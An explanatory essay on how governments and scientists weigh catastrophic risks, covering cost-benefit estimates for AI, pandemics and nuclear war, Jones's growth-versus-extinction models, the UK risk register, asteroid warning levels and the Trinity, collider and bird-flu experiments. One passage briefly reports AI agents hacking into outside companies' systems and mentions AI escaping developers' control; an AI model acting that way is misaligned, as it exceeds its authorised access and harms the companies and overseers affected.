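The philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they count only people alive today. They point out that basing policy on the value of trillions of future lives could require extreme sacrifices that voters would reject. Governments already use ordinary cost-benefit analysis as a standard tool, and it does not have this problem.

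Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for an AI disaster, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17%

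Spread evenly over the century, this risk is about 1.85% per decade. If a catastrophe killed five billion of nine billion people, each person would have a 5/9 chance of dying in it. Each American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, which Shulman and Thornley put at about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

At $10 million per life, the possible benefits are very large. Five-ninths of 340 million Americans is about 189 million people. A $100 billion programme would therefore be worthwhile for Americans alone if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe by more than one in 19,000:

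$100 billion ÷ (189 million × $10 million) ≈ 1/19,000

The programmes that Shulman and Thornley discuss include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, and safer laboratories.

Shulman and Thornley's estimate depends on several assumptions. Scientists disagree about whether smoke from a nuclear war would cause a famine large enough to kill five billion people. Estimates of the danger from AI also vary widely, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that it may be greater in later decades than in this one. They reply that, as with the €10 billion safeguard, the risk often only has to exceed some low level for a measure to be worth its cost. This argument is persuasive for cheap measures such as laboratory safety, which would also prevent smaller accidents, but less so for AI, because nobody has shown how much a given programme would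 reduce the risk.

### What risk is worth taking for faster growth?

The only benefit of spending discussed so far is greater safety. AI could also make people much richer, and in *The A.I. Dilemma* Jones asks how much risk of extinction that would justify. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up these risks to illustrate the trade-off.

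People should keep using AI as long as another year of growth is worth more than the lives they risk. They should stop when:

yearly risk × value of a year of life = yearly growth

Here the value of a year of life is measured as a multiple of yearly consumption. In the United States it is about $250,000, or six times the $40,000 that Jones uses for consumption per person. If the risk is 1% and growth is 10%, people should stop accepting the risk when the multiple reaches ten.

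How soon that happens depends on γ. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the multiple rises slowly. It reaches ten after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times as high and humanity has taken a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra consumption soon adds little to wellbeing, so people stop using AI after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use AI at all in either case.

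This model assumes that the economy would not grow without AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, shows that allowing for other growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. Jones's second model includes ordinary growth of 2% a year. In that model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt AI, and the technology may also double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

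| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because wellbeing has an upper limit. Longer lives change the answer much more, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption and so can make up for a larger chance of dying early.

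These limits apply to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while researchers reduce the risk. If a ten-year delay would halve the risk, most people could still expect to enjoy the longer lives, although some would die first.

The right value of γ is also uncertain. Economists often use about 2. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a reply to Jones's later paper, the economist Danial Lashkari instead derived values of 0.3 to 0.8 from studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income. With those values, Jones's models would justify even more risk than they do under logarithmic utility. For any γ of 1 or less, they justify any chance of extinction short of certainty in return for unlimited consumption, a result Jones himself calls unappealing.

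### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones's later paper assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend on reducing the danger. A rough version of the calculation multiplies three numbers. Jones supposes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01%, which gives a factor of 0.01. The risk itself is 1%, and an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption:

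0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

On these figures, society should spend at least 1.8% of GDP a year. In the full model's main case, the best policy is to spend much more, 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. In that case, the risk of extinction after ten years is 1%, and unlimited spending could eliminate half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67% and would cost the United States about $4.6 trillion a year. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

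Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions and without counting future generations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs but zero in a third, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In a January interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that even a 1% risk justifies economically large action. But with his other main assumptions unchanged, a 0.1% risk would justify no spending.

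That result depends on an assumed link between spending and safety, for which there is little evidence. A cheap measure that removed much of the danger would be worth buying even at 0.1%. Lashkari points out that it is also unclear what society would be buying, because most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how companies develop AI. Any benefits lost through slower progress would then have to be counted against those proposals. A government that repeated Jones's calculation separately for pandemics and nuclear war, and then spent all three amounts, would also make the mistake that Martin and Pindyck described.

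Governments have spent far less on another threat to everyone. Chevalier estimates generously that the United States spent $3 billion on defence against asteroids and thereby reduced the chance that one would wipe out its population within ten years by 12 in a million. This implies a value of about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the figure that Jones's method would use:

$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million) ≈ $735,000

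The estimate is rough, and the fact that society spends little does not prove that it should. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that voters may find it hard to judge whether spending on such an unlikely event is adequate. This would be harder still for AI, because experts disagree about the probability.

She also points to free-riding. A country that pays for road safety mainly protects its own people, but one that prevents extinction protects everyone. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a U.S. government that counted only their lives would ignore about 96% of the lives it saved. Other countries could let the United States pay for safety research, and if it slowed its own AI development instead, some might speed theirs up.

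## How do governments plan for disasters that have never happened?

To help choose which disasters to prepare for, many governments keep a national risk register, a list of emergencies that could strike the country, each scored for likelihood and severity. Britain first published one in 2008. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and is the public version of a classified assessment.

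### How the British register works

Each risk is assigned to a government department, which begins by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes this as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". Departments are told to write a "challenging yet plausible" scenario based on data, intelligence or past events, according to instructions that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence. If every department follows the same rule, the government avoids comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

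The department then estimates the chance that its scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For terrorism, cyberattacks and other deliberate harm, the period is two years, because such threats change faster. Officials judge these risks by considering the attackers' intent, their ability and the weakness of the target. They score a scenario's impact by combining seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and the loss of essential services, into one number. The scales below, with examples for deaths and cost, come from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025); the 2026 edition has the same likelihood bands.

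| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Panels of specialists, each with an independent chair, challenge departments' risk scores, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). But a department may also have to pay to prepare for the risks it scores, which could tempt it to understate them.

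The 2026 register has 95 entries. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, in a scenario where up to half the population falls ill. The government plans for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, instead of writing a separate plan for every entry. It maintains 23 response capabilities to deal with these consequences. Some of these capabilities would also help in a disaster that nobody had listed.

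### What the register leaves out

Emergency planners need a scenario they can prepare for, so they have good reason to set the most extreme cases aside. Those cases can still account for much of the danger. Suppose a new disease could take three forms, with these invented figures:

| Pandemic | Chance in five years | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Severe | 5% | 800,000 | 40,000 |
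| Extreme | 0.1% | 40 million | 40,000 |

If the department chooses the severe pandemic as its reasonable worst case, it leaves out an extreme pandemic that accounts for almost half of the expected deaths. Plans for 800,000 deaths may also be useless in a disaster that kills most doctors, drivers and power-station staff.

Like other risk matrices, the National Risk Register has open-ended bands at the top and bottom. A disaster that killed everyone in Britain would get the same impact score as the 2023 edition's pandemic scenario, which had up to 840,000 deaths. The Health and Safety Executive's limit for an industrial site is one accident with 50 or more deaths in 5,000 years. A site exactly at that limit has a 0.1% chance of such an accident in five years, which would get the register's lowest likelihood score.

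Assessing risks over only five years makes slow or distant dangers look negligible. Geologists have estimated that a supervolcano erupts about once in 17,000 years. That gives a chance of 0.03% over five years, but about 0.5% over an 80-year life. A five-year assessment made in 2026 would leave out a technology that might become dangerous in 2035, even if preparing for it would take ten years.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that officials also concentrate on harm inside Britain, even when they score events abroad. Britain has less than 1% of the world's people, so a score for a global catastrophe would reflect only a small part of the loss. The 2025 edition omits some global hazards altogether. It has entries for volcanic eruptions and severe space weather but none for an asteroid impact. The government keeps some sensitive risks out of the public version, but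 an asteroid impact is probably not one of them.

### Where AI stands

The register covers acute risks, which are events that call for an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life, and includes it in a separate analysis with climate change and antibiotic resistance. Officials stopped using the usual scoring for chronic risks because they found estimates of likelihood and impact less useful for lasting, widespread problems, so AI has no score of its own to compare with a pandemic's.

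AI affects the scores of other risks. Departments must show how it could aggravate the emergencies they assess, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The 2026 National Risk Register has seven new risks, including cyberattacks on water supplies, data infrastructure and police systems. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* links these attacks to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI.

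In February a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the technology department's AI risk register covers such scenarios. Classifying AI as a chronic risk suits its gradual effects on jobs or public trust better than it suits loss of control, because an AI system that escaped its developers' control could cause an emergency within days.

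ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that ministers have since promised to do more to prepare for serious incidents with autonomous AI, after AI agents hacked into outside companies' systems. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham is also setting up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

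### The Lords inquiry

A House of Lords committee chaired by Lord Arbuthnot had already examined many of the register's weaknesses in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in December 2021. The classified assessment then looked only two years ahead, which the committee thought was too short. It also found the process too secretive and too centralised. It criticised officials for treating disasters as separate events when one can set off another, and for paying too little attention to unlikely but devastating ones. The committee wanted a new office for preparedness under a government chief risk officer.

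The UK government accepted some of the committee's recommendations. It extended the risk assessment's horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards, and appointed a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office instead of a chief risk officer. The 2023 *National Risk Register* was the first edition based directly on the classified assessment. Ministers now make a yearly statement to Parliament on resilience, and in 2025 they published the analysis of chronic risks. The committee was not the only cause of these changes, since the pandemic had made the same weaknesses hard to ignore.

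Before Covid-19, the government based its worst-case pandemic scenario on influenza. In 2024, the public inquiry into the pandemic recommended that officials stop relying on a single scenario for each risk. Some risks now have several, and the Cabinet Office is reviewing its method with this in mind, but it won't start making the resulting changes until 2027. It has also promised independent panels to examine plans for crises that would affect the whole country, and tried out the idea in December 2025.

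Extra scenarios would help only if at least one were extreme. Three versions of a moderately bad pandemic, for example, would still leave out a pandemic that kills 40 million people.

### What Congress asked for and what RAND delivered

American legislators started with the worst outcomes. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Its definition of global catastrophic risk, quoted in AEI's *Global Existential Risks*, covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization". The Act lists six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

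Congress wanted expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It gave the Department of Homeland Security a year to report. The department and its emergency agency, FEMA, commissioned the assessment from a research centre run by RAND, which published it in October 2024, almost two years after the Act became law (RAND, 2024).

The researchers concluded that global catastrophic risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. They expected the risk from supervolcanoes and asteroids to stay roughly constant, so the increase comes from hazards that people influence, including AI.

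RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* estimates likelihood and consequences only "where feasible", and explains why it doesn't focus on probabilities. This is defensible for AI or nuclear war, where there is no record from which to calculate them. But it gives Congress a weak basis for dividing money among the six hazards it covers, because knowing that a risk is growing doesn't show whether it is large. Without probabilities, Congress couldn't tell that a constant risk of one in 1,000 is larger than a growing risk of one in a million.

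RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* also examined public opinion about the same hazards. Besides research, the Act required the department to add a strategy for protecting civilians to federal emergency plans and to test that strategy in an exercise. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a different kind of national risk register, due within 240 days, to quantify natural and deliberate threats to American infrastructure. This register has a narrower purpose than the Act, since a disease could kill millions of people without damaging bridges or power lines.

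### Action levels for asteroids

For one of the six hazards, governments and space agencies have agreed in advance when to act. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, and the blast injured around 1,500 people. Later that year the UN General Assembly endorsed plans for two groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network tracks asteroids and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, made up of space agencies, considers how to deflect them. They use these levels:

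| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Above 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit |
| Begin preparations on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Begin planning a space mission | Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

Planning for a mission to deflect an asteroid starts at a lower probability of impact than preparations on the ground, because a spacecraft takes years to build and a small push works only if it comes early. An evacuation can wait until astronomers know where the asteroid will fall.

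Asteroid 2024 YR4 was the first serious test of the levels. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, and within a month astronomers estimated a more than 1% chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. They judged from its brightness that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. The network issued a warning on 29 January 2025. The space agencies met in Vienna a few days later and decided that it was too early to recommend a mission, partly because nobody knew whether the asteroid was larger than 50 metres.

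NASA's estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February, then fell to about 0.004% within a week. Such a rise and fall is normal. Imagine that astronomers can narrow an asteroid's path down to a strip one million kilometres wide, with every position equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so the chance of a hit is:

12,700 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1.3%

Better observations shrink the strip where the asteroid might pass to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still inside it, the chance of impact rises to 3.2%, although the asteroid has not changed course. A further observation may then show that the Earth lies outside the strip, and the chance drops almost to zero. Most warnings issued at a 1% chance of impact should end this way. If officials don't explain this, they may seem to have raised a false alarm.

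The warning went out as agreed, and nobody had to argue under pressure about when to tell the public. The more expensive steps remain largely untested. The estimated chance of impact never came near the 10% level for starting preparations on the ground, and the danger passed before any government had to pay for a mission. If the danger had remained, the later finding that the asteroid was about 60 metres wide would have made it much harder to put off planning one.

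Asteroids are also an unusually easy case. Astronomers can calculate an orbit from observations, and separate teams in America and Europe reach similar answers. No company makes money from an asteroid, so nobody has a commercial reason to want a higher threshold. And it is easier to agree on a 1% action level, which triggers work, than on how much risk people should accept.

### Why most governments state no tolerance

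Neither the British register nor the American Act sets a maximum acceptable probability for a national or global catastrophe, although regulators publish such limits for individual chemical sites and reactors. Part of the reason is that a regulator can close a plant but cannot prevent a volcanic eruption. This does not fully explain the difference, because the Dutch government has legal standards for floods, which are also natural hazards, and many of the worst dangers come from activities that governments could restrict.

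Politicians may gain little from preventing a disaster that would probably not have happened before the next election. In a 2009 paper, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. That evidence concerns floods and storms, which voters have seen, and they are probably even less likely to reward preventing something unprecedented. Governments can also put off preparation to deal with more urgent business. Before Covid-19, British officials paused much of their work on pandemics to get ready for leaving the European Union without a deal.

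Responsibility is also often unclear. Britain assigns each risk to a lead department, but the Covid-19 inquiry found a confusing mass of bodies with overlapping duties. A catastrophe that disrupted food, power and hospitals together would involve most of them. In the United States, Congress gave the assessment of catastrophic risks to a department that controls neither nuclear weapons nor AI companies. Asteroids are again the exception, because NASA has had a planetary defence office since 2016. An office with a single task has good reason to ask for clear rules on when to act, but one example is not enough to establish that having such an office led to the rules for asteroids.

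The free-riding that Chevalier described is another obstacle. Toby Ord noted in 2020 that the body supporting the international ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. More than 180 countries belonged to the treaty, and any of them could have funded it alone. But free-riding does not always prevent action when one rich country can do the job by itself. The United States pays for most of the world's search for dangerous asteroids, even though other countries benefit.

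Officials can also be criticised for the value they put on a life. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency published an analysis of air pollution that, in one version, valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults. Critics called this the "senior death discount", and the agency's head soon abandoned it. Experiments suggest that even considering a trade-off between lives and money can damage an official's reputation. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between spending $1 million to save a boy's life and spending it on other needs. Participants thought worse of an administrator who saved the boy after long deliberation than of one who quickly decided to save him.

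One way round this is to set a standard for preparedness rather than for deaths. PwC's *Connecting for continuity in crisis*, a consultancy report that draws on the experience of company leaders, calls on the British government to measure how ready the country is and then set minimum expectations. A government could promise, for example, to restore water within a certain number of days. That would be useful after a power failure, but it wouldn't help a government decide what chance of extinction is too high.

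How officials express a limit may matter as much as the limit itself. The Health and Safety Executive's upper limit for a member of the public is a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000. If all 69 million people in Britain faced that risk from one hazard, about 6,900 of them would die in an average year. A minister could defend one in 10,000 as a technical standard, but would find it much harder to announce a limit of 6,900 deaths a year.

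## Who decided when an experiment might have harmed everyone?

Governments seldom state what chance of a national catastrophe they would accept. Scientists have sometimes had to decide for themselves, because someone feared that a planned experiment could kill people worldwide. They did so before the first nuclear test, before two particle colliders started up, and when virologists began to make bird flu more contagious.

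### Trinity and the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the air. Its heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and if each fusion released enough energy to cause others, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, two leaders of the American bomb project, worried that Germany was building its own bomb and decided to go ahead while they worked out how large the danger was.

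The physicists who did the calculations were helping to build the bomb. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report of August 1946, a year after the test, though the wartime reasoning was probably similar. A reaction can spread through the air only if:

energy released by fusion > energy lost as radiation

The three physicists made pessimistic assumptions, for instance that every collision between nitrogen nuclei causes a reaction. Even so, the energy losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. At the most dangerous temperatures the losses were less than three times the gains, a thin margin. But a fission bomb would have to use up more than 1,000 tonnes of fuel to heat a large enough ball of air to those temperatures. The bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945 contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

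The report gives no probability, and its last lines call for more work because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor. The only known limit comes from an interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck for a magazine in 1959. By her account, he had decided to stop the test if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and the calculated figure came out slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that limit meant:

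3/1,000,000 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900 expected deaths

There are good reasons to doubt this story. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a figure. He asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. The number is also uncertain, since Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Kent still thinks Compton probably said something of the kind, because Compton never publicly corrected Buck.

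Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so the danger that had justified any such risk was gone.

The project's leaders and the army decided whether to test. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in a 2017 book that he had found no evidence that the scientists ever told the country's civilian leaders about the fear. Hitler did hear of a similar fear. An account quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* says he was unhappy at the idea that the Earth might turn into a glowing star under his rule. The American public learned of Compton's limit 14 years after the test.

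One outsider, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman, objected after the war. In March 1946, before an underwater test in the Pacific, he wrote to Bethe that the case for taking even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He worried less about the world ending than about people turning against science if they learned how thin the evidence for safety had been.

### A collider on Long Island

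In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner, who feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, might create a black hole. The collider would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that a black hole was not a credible danger, but he mentioned another possibility, a hypothetical lump of matter called a strangelet, which contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it could absorb one nucleus after another until it had turned the Earth into a dense ball about 100 metres across. Wilczek called such a disaster implausible, but newspapers took up the story.

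Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists for a safety report (Johnson, *The Black Hole Case*, 2009). They included Wilczek and Wit Busza, who led an experiment at the new machine. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues) relies mainly on theory. A dangerous strangelet would have to meet four conditions, all of which experts thought unlikely. For example, it would need a negative charge, while theory strongly suggests a positive one.

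The four physicists supported this with an argument from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with other matter for billions of years. If such collisions could cause a disaster, one should have happened already. The argument works best for a third fear, that a collision might make empty space itself collapse into a different state and destroy everything. Comparable natural collisions have happened about 10⁴⁷ times in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years, so the chance that it would set off a collapse is at most about:

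2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

For strangelets the comparison is weaker. Cosmic rays have struck iron on the Moon about 2 × 10²² times at RHIC's energy or above, and the Moon is still there. But a cosmic ray hits a target that is standing still, so any strangelet would fly off at high speed and probably break up in the lunar soil. RHIC's two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. On cautious assumptions, a strangelet on the Moon was a million times less likely to survive than one at RHIC, so only 2 × 10¹⁶ of those collisions count:

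2 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁶) = 1/100,000

Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, tried to close this gap by looking at cosmic rays that collide head-on in space (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*). Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars and later destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in 1,000 years, which puts the risk from ten years of RHIC below one in 50 million. Jaffe and colleagues point out that this argument has a gap too. A strangelet that decayed after a fraction of a second would never reach a star, but at RHIC it might last long enough to start absorbing nuclei. They thought such a strangelet highly contrived.

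### Kent's objection

Nobody had said how small the risk needed to be. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven physicists wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected, and they removed the phrase. In the revised version, they gave tighter bounds and said they were not trying to decide what risk is acceptable.

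Kent multiplied the bounds by the world's population, then about six billion:

1/50,000,000 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 deaths

1/100,000 × 6,000,000,000 = 60,000 deaths

The physicist Adrian Kent argued that no government would have approved the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) if it had been certain to kill 120 people. A one in 50 million chance of killing all six billion people then alive gives the same expected number of deaths. He argued that this risk is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths if society dislikes large losses at least in proportion to their size.

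The CERN theorists had also claimed that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as the bound allows, one in 500 million a year, RHIC would be expected to destroy the Earth once in that time.

These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may be zero. Similarly, someone who has driven for a single day without an accident knows only that accidents probably happen less than about once a day, which is little evidence of how dangerous the driving is. Kent accepted this, but argued that an upper limit can reassure people by itself only if they would accept a risk that high.

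To find a suitable limit, Kent turned to British rules on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the risk to the most exposed group below one in a million a year. If an accident there would kill about five people, the same expected loss for the whole world gives:

5 × 1/1,000,000 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

That is about 1,000 times stricter than the Health and Safety Executive's line for industrial accidents when extended to the whole world population. If future generations also count, Kent's limit falls to about 10⁻²² a year.

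Alvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN theorists, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the number of people on Earth. Jaffe and his colleagues gave the better reply that the case for safety rested on theory and did not need the bounds. Some people at both laboratories discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the chance of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent answered that if an industry killed 10,000 bystanders a year, nobody would excuse it on the grounds that far more people die of natural causes.

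The most serious problem with Kent's limit is that no safety argument could show that an experiment meets it, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is far greater than 10⁻¹⁵. Kent's practical advice doesn't depend on the exact number. He wanted society to agree on limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the result to take part in the debate. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he suggested that one group make the case for safety and another look for flaws in it.

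Brookhaven started the collider in 2000. Kent understood that the US government had authorised it based partly on the uncorrected review, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. The public had heard the reassurance but little about the correction. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version.

### The Large Hadron Collider and the courts

CERN faced similar fears before it switched on a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 2008. This time the main worry was black holes. One made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, but a collider might make one slow enough to stay. CERN's reviewers therefore used white dwarfs and neutron stars as evidence. These stars are dense enough to have stopped even the fast black holes made by cosmic rays, yet they have survived for very long periods. The reviewers, most of whom worked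 for CERN, concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns" and set no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

Their argument may well be right, but they had a lot to lose. Johnson notes that CERN expected about half the world's particle physicists to use its machines. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled an even larger collider in Texas after spending $2 billion, and many physicists lost their jobs. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the CERN reviewers, said in 2008 that most member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". The physicist Francesco Calogero complained in 2000 that many colleagues cared more about the public relations effect of their statements about RHIC than about complete objectivity.

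Wagner and Luis Sancho sued to stop the collider. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), for lack of jurisdiction. The United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote at CERN. Wilczek, who had reviewed RHIC's safety, signed a friend-of-the-court brief.

The Ninth Circuit, in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), upheld the dismissal. The judges held that a "speculative fear of future harm" does not give anyone the right to sue, and that a ruling against the US government would not have stopped CERN anyway. Neither American court decided whether the collider was safe. Courts have good reason to turn away people who cannot show a credible threat, because otherwise anyone could halt a project by claiming without evidence that it might cause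 a disaster. But the rule is a poor fit for extinction risks, because nobody would be left to sue after the harm had happened.

### Making viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Supporters hoped the work would help them recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic. Such a pandemic could reach every country, though it would probably not kill everyone.

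Estimates of the risk differed by a factor of at least three million. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby put the chance of starting a pandemic at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory did such work. Using the higher figure, and assuming that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, they calculated an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier replied that, with his own laboratory's precautions, a pandemic was likely less than once in 33 billion years. He had a direct interest in the answer, and his figure, like Kent's limit, is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in the argument behind it.

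In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more deadly or more contagious. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for much of this research, commissioned a risk-benefit assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with no experiments of its own to defend. Gryphon's 2016 report mostly compares the risks of altered viruses with those of natural ones, because there was too little data on laboratory mistakes to calculate the absolute chance of a pandemic.

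A federal advisory board then recommended extra review for the most worrying experiments. It asked whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question, but it proposed no maximum probability of harm. The government adopted much of this advice and lifted the pause in December 2017. A panel of officials reviewed the proposals in private, and the government did not publish their names. The panel cleared new work by Kawaoka and Fouchier in 2018, and the public found out from a journalist the following year.

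These rules applied only to federally funded research. In 2022 Boston University researchers combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the coronavirus. The university said it had not needed NIH's clearance because it had paid for the work itself. The city's public health commission had approved the experiments.

A broader federal policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. That summer NIH halted dozens of projects. The September 2025 deadline passed without a new policy. The order describes the research it covers by its possible effects, such as making a disease more contagious, and sets no limit on the chance of a pandemic.

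### Who could have said no?

| | Trinity | Colliders | Virus experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who estimated the risk | Physicists on the bomb project | Mostly physicists with ties to the laboratories | Researchers on both sides, then a paid consultancy |
| Limit set before the estimate | Three in a million, if Buck's account is right | None | None |
| Who decided | The project's leaders and the army | The laboratories and the governments that paid | Mainly the agencies that paid |
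| Whether the public knew beforehand | No | Yes | Partly |

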